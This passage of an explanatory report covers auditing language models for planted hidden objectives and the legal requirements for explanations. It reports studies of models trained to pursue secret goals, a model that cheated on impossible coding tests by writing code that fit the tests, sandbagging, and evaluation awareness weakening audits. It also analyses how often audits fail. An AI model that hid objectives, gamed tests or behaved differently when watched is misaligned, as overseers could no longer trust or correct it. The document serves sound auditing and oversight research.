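The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version helped partly because it did more of the work for the agent.

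Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these reports. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their tests followed up Petri's suggestions rather than their own ideas.

The agent could also see relevant evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. SAEs showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. Evidence is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the secret, so an SAE feature that looks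 like strong evidence after the exercise may have been of little use to the auditor during it.

The detection rate in an external audit describes the whole procedure, including the person or agent who reads the tool's output. A developer who shows that a "deception" feature is active on deceptive text has tested only the tool. Estimating how often an audit would succeed also requires testing whether auditors who don't know the answer notice that feature among thousands of others.

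### Looking for what other models lack

One way to make a planted feature stand out is to remove everything that the model shares with its peers. In July 2026, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed training one dictionary on several models at once, which they call an atlas. For the same piece of text, an encoder E turns the activations of four reference models into a single set of feature strengths, and each model i has its own decoder Dᵢ:

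z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

To audit a new model, the researchers leave the atlas unchanged and fit only a new decoder D, which rebuilds the new model's activation h from the reference models' features. The residual is whatever this decoder misses:

r = h − Dz

They then train a second SAE on the residual, which is the part of the activation that the atlas cannot rebuild. If the new model's activation is (3, 1, 2) and the atlas can rebuild only (3, 1, 0), the residual is (0, 0, 2). The second SAE therefore needs no features for the part that other models share.

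Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and held out Mistral and Qwen in turn as the model to audit. They gave each three hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs (three random seeds per model), a feature for the planted objective ranked first in the residual SAE. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder trained on two models. They did not train these alternatives for Qwen.

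The ranking is less impressive because the search was not blind. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on answers to prompts that brought out the objective than on answers to neutral prompts. An auditor who already has such prompts has found most of the secret. The researchers also trained the residual SAE on those answers, which made up about 59% of its training tokens for the dessert objective on Mistral. The ordinary SAE was trained on 400 million tokens, so the different training text may explain part of the gap in rank.

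Suppressing six residual directions while the model wrote its answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. This supports a causal link between the directions and the behaviour, although the edit sometimes made answers generic. The behaviour's rate on neutral prompts was 0% both before and after the edit, so this comparison does not show that the edit left other abilities intact.

The method also found a group of features that nobody had planted. They appeared in Qwen's residual when the researchers held Qwen out, and they concerned emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing them reduced the share of Qwen's answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the social-issue prompts tested.

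This result holds only relative to the four comparison models, which Wu and Che describe as Western-trained. If the panel had included models with training closer to Qwen's, the atlas might have accounted for the same features. An objective shared by every reference model would not stand out either. Even for models in the panel, the atlas left 31–53% of the variation in activations unexplained, so a residual feature can reflect poor reconstruction rather than a real difference between models.

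### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and then searches for one without success. Let p be the initial probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the 46.9% that white-box tools achieved on their best group of models, and assuming no false alarms, this gives

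0.1 × 0.531 / (0.1 × 0.531 + 0.9) = 5.6%

If 100 of 1,000 models had a hidden objective, the search would find about 47 of them and nothing in the 900 clean models. About 953 models would pass, and about 53 of those would have a hidden objective.

| Detection rate | Source in *AuditBench* | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average across tools, hardest group of models | 8.0% |
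| 40.2% | Chat only, documents with SFT | 6.2% |
| 46.9% | White-box tools, documents with SFT | 5.6% |
| 86.6% | Scaffolded text completion, documents with SFT | 1.5% |

White-box tools therefore improve the result by about half a percentage point over chat alone, even in the group where they worked best. A search would need a detection rate of about 91% to lower the probability from 10% to 1%, and about 99% to lower it to 0.1%.

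How much repeating the search helps depends on whether the runs fail independently. If every run had an independent 46.9% chance of success, ten failed runs would reduce the probability that the behaviour is present to about 0.02%. If the agent always finds 46.9% of behaviours and never finds the others, ten failures provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 5.6%. The *AuditBench* results fall between these extremes, because the agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others hardly ever. An auditor gains more from trying a different method than from repeating one that may consistently miss the behaviour.

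The assumption of no false alarms is generous, and *AuditBench* cannot test it because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The agent always makes ten guesses, so at least nine are usually wrong, and in a real audit somebody has to check them. If auditors wrongly accused 20% of clean models, a failed search would leave the probability of a hidden objective at 6.9%. An accusation would also be weak evidence, since only 21% of accused models would have one. If the false-alarm rate equalled the detection rate, the search result would not change the probability. The concern is realistic because auditors in the sandbagging game accused every clean model in the first phase.

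### How the planted model's training changes the score

A detection rate measured on models with planted behaviours applies to a real model only if that model is about as hard to audit. *AuditBench* shows that audit difficulty varies greatly with how the same behaviour is planted, and two further studies examined why.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and others brought up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This meant that any remaining differences in the tools' success could not be simply because some models showed the quirk more strongly than others.

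Results varied widely. A quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise in practice. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 16.3% for their students. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

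The best results also generally required giving the tool a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk, for comparison. An outside auditor of a commercial model may not have such a copy. If the objective arose during the model's main training, a copy without it may not exist.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) argued that training can damage a model in ways that do not show up in how often it produces the planted behaviour. Two versions of the cake-baking model each gave the planted answers about 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The damage also affected how well the tools worked. Across 19 models from the earlier study, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

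Wang and colleagues then audited 163 versions of a medical model with a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age. Race was the easiest bias to find, and SAEs, honesty steering and a variant of the logit lens all helped find it. Age was the hardest, and honesty steering made the results worse. Audits revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. These correlations do not prove that the loss of accuracy or quality changed the results, but they suggest that making a model with a planted bias more realistic can make it either easier or harder to audit.

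### Planted and natural behaviour

The more basic doubt is whether planted properties resemble the ones that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent looked for surprising answers in tens of thousands of conversations, most from real users, and then edited the prompts to find out what caused those answers.

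In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which is good evidence that the names had misled the model.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They then let it consult SAE features, activation oracles, or another tool that describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. A weak investigating agent is therefore unlikely to fully explain the poor results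 of white-box tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still predicts that a capable agent with varied tools could make deception hard to hide, but leaves open how to give such agents a clear advantage.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools did well in earlier games. A model trained to keep a secret word often has that word in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the Gemma example, the tools might show "maximum" and "range", which are already visible in the prompt. The auditor needs to know that the names caused the error, and the tools rarely revealed this kind of link. For edits that did change the behaviour, descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

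This is strong evidence that success on planted quirks does not carry over to explaining ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because the behaviours were mostly everyday errors and habits with a cause in the prompt. The predictor also could not change the prompt or the activations, because doing so could have given away the answer. A model that pursued a secret goal across many conversations might contain an out-of-place concept, as models with planted quirks do, or it might pursue the goal through concepts that are each ordinary, such as "the user" and "approval". Nobody has a confirmed natural example of such a model to check.

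Planted models could also be harder to audit than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so. A model that developed the same habit by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Szablewski and colleagues, however, expect properties acquired earlier in training to be harder to find, because their traces would be more spread out.

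Until researchers know which effect dominates, an auditor should calculate how much a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden behavior under several detection rates, including those from models whose planted behaviors were hardest to find. If the true rate were as low as the 16.3% that activation oracles achieved on student models, a search that found nothing would lower that probability only from 10% to 8.5%.

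## How outside auditors get access to internals and reproduce a finding

In an auditing game, the organisers decide how much of the model the auditors can see. An auditor of a commercial model has to get access from the company being audited, and a second auditor needs the same access to check the finding. If the second auditor can't get it, a regulator has to take the first auditor's finding on trust.

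### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Evidence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Test results, and failures found by varying the prompt |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations | Attacks guided by probabilities, and readings of whatever activations the developer supplies |
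| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | Gradients, circuits, interventions and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The full weights | The same evidence, on the auditor's own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Checks of the data, the training methods and the developer's own tests |

An auditor who can run any code on the model can use every technique in the table without taking a copy of the weights. The dispute over access is therefore more about whether the developer will run an outsider's code than whether it will hand over the weights.

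The boundary of grey-box access is less clear. Casper and colleagues rule out mechanistic interpretability at that level in their table, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list SAEs among the techniques possible with information about a single layer. An auditor with one layer's activations can train an SAE or a probe and read features, but also needs to run the rest of the model to test whether removing a feature changes the model's decision.

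An auditor with a model's full weights still needs documents from the developer to learn how many SAEs the developer trained before choosing one. Several auditing tools also compare the model with an earlier copy of it, which the auditor has to get separately.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but they won't if the model recognises the audit and behaves differently.

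### The developers' case for withholding internals

If a company's model weights are stolen, the company loses its product, and the thief could remove the safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft, manipulation and data leaks among the dangers of remote evaluation, and they include nation states among the possible attackers. Each additional person with access also gives attackers another way in.

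Developers want to protect more than the weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

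Security is a strong reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason not to let them run tests on the developer's own machines. Trade secrets are harder to protect under that arrangement, because a good audit may reveal how the company trained the model, and the auditor may need that information to explain the finding.

### Who makes the dictionary, the prompts and the labels

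Even when an auditor has deep access, a developer that trains the SAE can influence the result without falsifying anything. Suppose a "deception" feature appears in half of all SAEs trained on a certain layer. If the developer trains ten, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one lacks the feature, and the developer can submit that one. It could also train the SAE on text in which deception is rare, which makes a separate feature for it less likely.

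The safest remedy is for the auditor to train a dictionary inside the developer's systems. This can take a lot of compute, since training may require billions of tokens even for a small model. In a less demanding option, the developer trains the dictionaries, but the auditor chooses the training text and seeds after the developer has finalized the model. The developer then has to hand over every run.

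Control of the prompts matters just as much, because a feature can stay inactive throughout a test if no prompt contains what triggers it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor can still accept prompts suggested by the developer, who knows where the model has misbehaved before, but should report those results separately from results on prompts the developer has never seen.

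Labels are the easiest part for an auditor to produce independently of the developer. A feature for deceiving an evaluator might be active mostly on formal emails, and the developer's labelling model could label it "workplace correspondence" and get a good score. To write a new label, the auditor needs only the passages that activate the feature, and should preferably use another company's model and not see the developer's label. The auditor should also choose the text those passages are drawn from, because otherwise the developer could leave out the revealing ones.

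### Reproducing a finding without releasing the weights

Suppose that an auditor reports that removing a gender feature changes 3% of a model's hiring decisions. A second auditor could check this without obtaining the weights:

1. **Fix the evidence.** The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and of the SAE, and publishes both. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one.
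2. **Reveal the prompts.** The auditor sends the test CVs only after the developer has published the hashes, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them.
3. **Load a secure enclave.** This is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the CVs, and neither can see the other's files.
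4. **Check the program.** The chip signs a statement containing hashes of the software and files in the enclave. Both parties compare these with the agreed versions.
5. **Run the test.** The program computes the decisions with and without the feature, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and releases only the agreed results.
6. **Repeat it.** The second auditor runs the same CVs, to check the calculation, and then a new set, to check that the finding holds beyond the original sample.

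The two runs may not match exactly. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which produces small rounding differences. These can make a TopK SAE keep one feature instead of another when both scores are close to the cut-off. The auditors should therefore agree in advance how much difference they will tolerate.

The developer also needs a limit on what leaves the enclave, because enough detailed output could help someone imitate the model. For the hiring claim, the program could release two interview rates and a confidence interval. An auditor searching for unknown features needs far more output. Recording 64 active features for each of ten million tokens, at about five bytes per feature, produces 3.2 gigabytes. This is less than 1% of the size of a 400-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, but it may still reveal a lot about how the model works.

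An enclave runs the ordinary computation, so it adds far less computing work than a mathematical proof would. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection on several generations of such hardware. Tlaie and Farrell therefore treat enclaves as one layer of defence, alongside physical safeguards and contracts.

### Proving which model answered

The hash ties the evidence to a file, but it doesn't show that customers are using that file. The developer could submit a carefully trained model for the audit and serve customers a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can solve this problem by convincing a checker that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, here the weights.

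In November 2026, Anthropic released a working prototype called FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a model once and then proves that this model produced each response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs of running it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters:

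| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

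That overhead is far too high for all of a company's traffic but practical for an audit. At the measured speed, one H100 could prove 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours, and the proofs would take up 188 gigabytes. Checking them 24 at a time, one per thread, would take about two and a half hours if the checks did not slow each other down. An auditor could pose as an ordinary customer, collect responses and then demand proofs for a random sample, provided the developer had kept the records needed to produce them.

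Llama 4 Maverick's total size somewhat overstates the scale at which the method was tested, because the model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. A model that used all 400 billion would use more than twenty times as many per token, and applying the method to it would probably take much more compute.

FlashProve proves that a model gave a reply, but an auditor of internals needs proof that a feature was active. The system could in principle be extended to cover this, since a model has to compute its activations to produce a reply. For an activation of 5,000 numbers and a dictionary of a million features, the SAE's encoder would add about 5 billion multiplications per token to the model's roughly 17 billion. The proof would establish the feature's strength, but not whether its label was right.

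The proof system also needs checking. The FlashProve team used Lean, a proof assistant, to prove that its protocol is sound and to write one of its two verifiers. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### When a certificate lapses

Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a certificate tied to the old hash no longer applies. The hash changes completely after either a trivial correction or months of retraining, so the auditor needs other evidence to decide how much testing to repeat.

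After a model is fine-tuned, the auditor should treat every claim about its internals as lapsed. Rerunning the original tests is a sensible start, but the old SAE may have no feature for something the model has just learned. The auditor should therefore measure the SAE's reconstruction error on the new model and, if the certificate claims that something is absent from the model, train a new SAE and search again. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the developer's certificate covers only the version the customer started with.

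Storing the weights at lower precision calls for a similar check. A new system prompt or tool doesn't change the weights or the hash, but it can put the model in situations the audit didn't cover. A certificate should therefore list the permitted prompts, tools and numerical precision along with the hash, and lapse when any of them changes.

With FlashProve, committing to an updated model takes another 39 minutes. Repeating the audit would take far longer, so a company that updates its model every few weeks could spend much of the year without a valid certificate. It could avoid this by keeping the certified version in service until the auditor has finished auditing the next one.

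### What European rules give an auditor

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. If they find no evaluator, they have to account for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment.

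The Code provides for evaluation teams to have adequate access, including activations and gradients where appropriate. In principle, this is enough for the methods auditors use to examine internals. The Code does not specify who decides what is appropriate, who trains the dictionary, or who writes the labels.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulator's powers are separate from the rights of people affected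 by an AI decision.

Article 92 does not mention activations or weights, though "other technical means" could well include running an auditor's program in an enclave. The Commission would have to ask for this specifically in its request. If it asked only for an API that returned text, its experts would have the same black-box access as any customer.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company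 equipment and office space. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but said it was not feasible at the time.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

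Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and financial independence, and they rule out anyone who holds equity in the company. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could still revoke access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

METR's reviews show how much these terms matter. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) makes an absence claim, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. As with repeated searches, the four arguments are much stronger together only if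 they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and this could weaken several of the arguments at once.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

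Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's argument but could not rerun the tests behind it. They worked under terms that predated the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In November, METR had far more information but could publish less of it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

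In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have more reason to trust this judgement than one based on a single document, but they are less able to check it. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might well disagree. Giving a second organisation that access would test this without publishing any secrets.

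### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) compare what a rule requires with what outsiders can check. For each law or guideline i, they estimate Aᵢ, the level of access implicit in the evidence it accepts, and Vᵢ, the level that independent evaluators can normally get. They place both on a scale that runs from behaviour, through documents, grey-box access and white-box access, to "state-embedded" access. The audit gap is the distance from Vᵢ up to Aᵢ.

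They code a rule green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if secure arrangements could in principle provide the missing access, and red if the rule requires access that evaluators do not have at scale. None of their seven main cases is green throughout. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest, because much of it concerns properties that behavioural tests can measure. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk, is amber, and California's SB-53 is red. They also propose a pilot protocol for narrowing the gap in access.

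Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a matter of judgement. Their table gives Article 55 and SB-53 the same entry for access (behaviour plus documents) but colours one amber and the other red, because they read SB-53's claims about catastrophic capability as implicitly requiring evidence from inside the model. Someone who thinks the statute requires only disclosure could reasonably choose a different colour. Seth and Sankarapu report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed cases.

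Ranking access on a single scale is also debatable. Casper and colleagues treat documents as a separate kind of access, which can supply evidence that full weights cannot. An evaluator who has every internal document but can't run the model is missing different evidence from one who has the weights but no documents, and a single ranking can't show that difference.

Seth and Sankarapu estimate Vᵢ using only access that was routinely available under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. METR's placement inside Anthropic would therefore not change any of their codes, although it gives one evaluator much deeper access to one company.

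## What current law requires of an explanation

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model rejects someone. The applicant may want an explanation to contest the decision. The recruiter needs one to judge whether to follow the model, and the regulator needs one to check whether the company obeys the law. European and American laws require different things for each of the three, and a court applies a further test before it admits an explanation as expert evidence.

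An explanation can describe a model's behaviour or its internal computation. Anyone who can run the model can test a claim about its behaviour, such as "The model would have accepted you with two more years of experience." Testing a claim about the internals, such as "A feature for short careers lowered your score," means intervening on the model's computation. None of the main legal provisions clearly requires an account of the internals, although most permit one.

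### What the GDPR gives the person affected

When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

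A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave no further explanation, and the city authority responsible for enforcement took no action because it considered the existing one sufficient.

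A Vienna court then had to decide what the agency had to tell her. Its expert recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving CK a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the figures.

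The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex to explain. By the same reasoning, a company could not satisfy Article 15 by sending a rejected applicant its model's weights or a file of several thousand labelled features.

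The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is often called a counterfactual explanation, and producing one requires only running the system again with changed inputs.

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out a reason. Suppose lender A accepts anyone with a monthly income of at least €2,000. Lender B uses the same limit but first adds €400 to the income of people in a favoured postcode. Both lenders could truthfully tell an applicant who earns €1,700 and lives elsewhere that €300 more would have been enough. At lender B, a favoured postcode would also have been enough, because it would have raised the applicant's adjusted income to €2,100. The Court says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, so lender B would have to mention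 the postcode. It could measure the postcode's effect by changing the postcode in the input, without looking inside the system.

Counterfactuals are harder to produce for a language model, which may answer the same input differently each time. If a model rejects an application 60% of the time, rerunning a rejected application unchanged will produce an acceptance 40% of the time, so the company has to compare acceptance rates over many runs. A language model may also infer things that nobody entered as data, as when the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study responded to membership of a college's alumni network. The GDPR does not require an internal test, but one could help the company discover what the model had inferred.

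The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise such a secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority can therefore check a simple explanation against details that the person never receives. The Court of Justice did not specify how closely the explanation must match those details.

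### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to either give the applicant its specific reasons or say how to request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The statute itself imposes this duty, so the duty does not depend on guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the detailed rules in Regulation B.

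Under Regulation B, the lender must state its principal reasons for denying credit. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

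For systems that award points for each factor, the commentary describes two ways to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The two methods can rank the reasons differently, as in this invented example:

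| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 30 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 24 | 25 | 1 | 28 | 4 |

A lender that gave only one reason would name income under the first method and time in the current job under the second. The commentary allows both methods, along with any other method that produces substantially similar results.

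A points system is simple enough that its formula also describes its internal computation. A language model does not award separate points for income and debts, so a lender using one would have to estimate each factor's influence, for example by changing one factor at a time. The lender could use evidence from inside the model for this, but the rule does not require it. The lender would also have no points table to compare its results with, so it would be hard to tell whether they are "substantially similar".

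Internal evidence could still matter if someone challenges a notice. For example, if removing information about applicants' neighbourhoods from the model's activations reversed many refusals, a notice that mentioned only income would be open to doubt.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions made without human involvement. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that someone makes based on an AI system's output. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

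*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording of Article 86. The article requires the organisation using the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

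A recruiter could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that a model ranked the applicants, that the recruiter interviewed only the top 20, and that the applicant ranked 35th mainly because of limited experience. This explanation describes the system's role but not its internals. The claim about experience has to be true, but the recruiter could establish that by testing how the ranking changes with different CVs.

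It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

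For systems already in use, the employer seems to have the stronger argument that Article 86 does not apply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. On this reading of Article 111, an employer that keeps an unchanged 2026 hiring tool might never owe an explanation under Article 86, although it could still owe one under the GDPR. An applicant could argue that Article 86 applies anyway, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III and needs no other rule.

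### What the person overseeing the system needs

Article 13 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations and people who use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must include instructions that state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

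The words "where applicable" weaken this requirement. A provider whose system offers no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe, as long as users can interpret the output in some other way. For a hiring model, the provider might say that a score of 80 means 80% of past applicants with that score passed the interview. A recruiter could use the score sensibly without knowing how the model computed it.

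Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. This duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Of all the provisions on explanations, Article 14 comes closest to mentioning interpretability tools. A provider could offer a display of active SAE features as such a tool, but "for example" means it could also choose something else.

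The word "correctly" limits what a provider can offer. If a feature labelled "relevant experience" mainly responded to formal language, a recruiter who relied on the label would misinterpret the model's output. A provider that displays features should therefore be able to show that their labels are accurate. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the danger of relying too heavily on a system, and a convincing but wrong label could increase that danger.

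Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed provisions, so providers of hiring systems do not have to comply with them until December 2027. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, nevertheless advises providers and users to continue preparing.

### What an authority can see

The provider of a high-risk system must also prepare technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's optimisation goal, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

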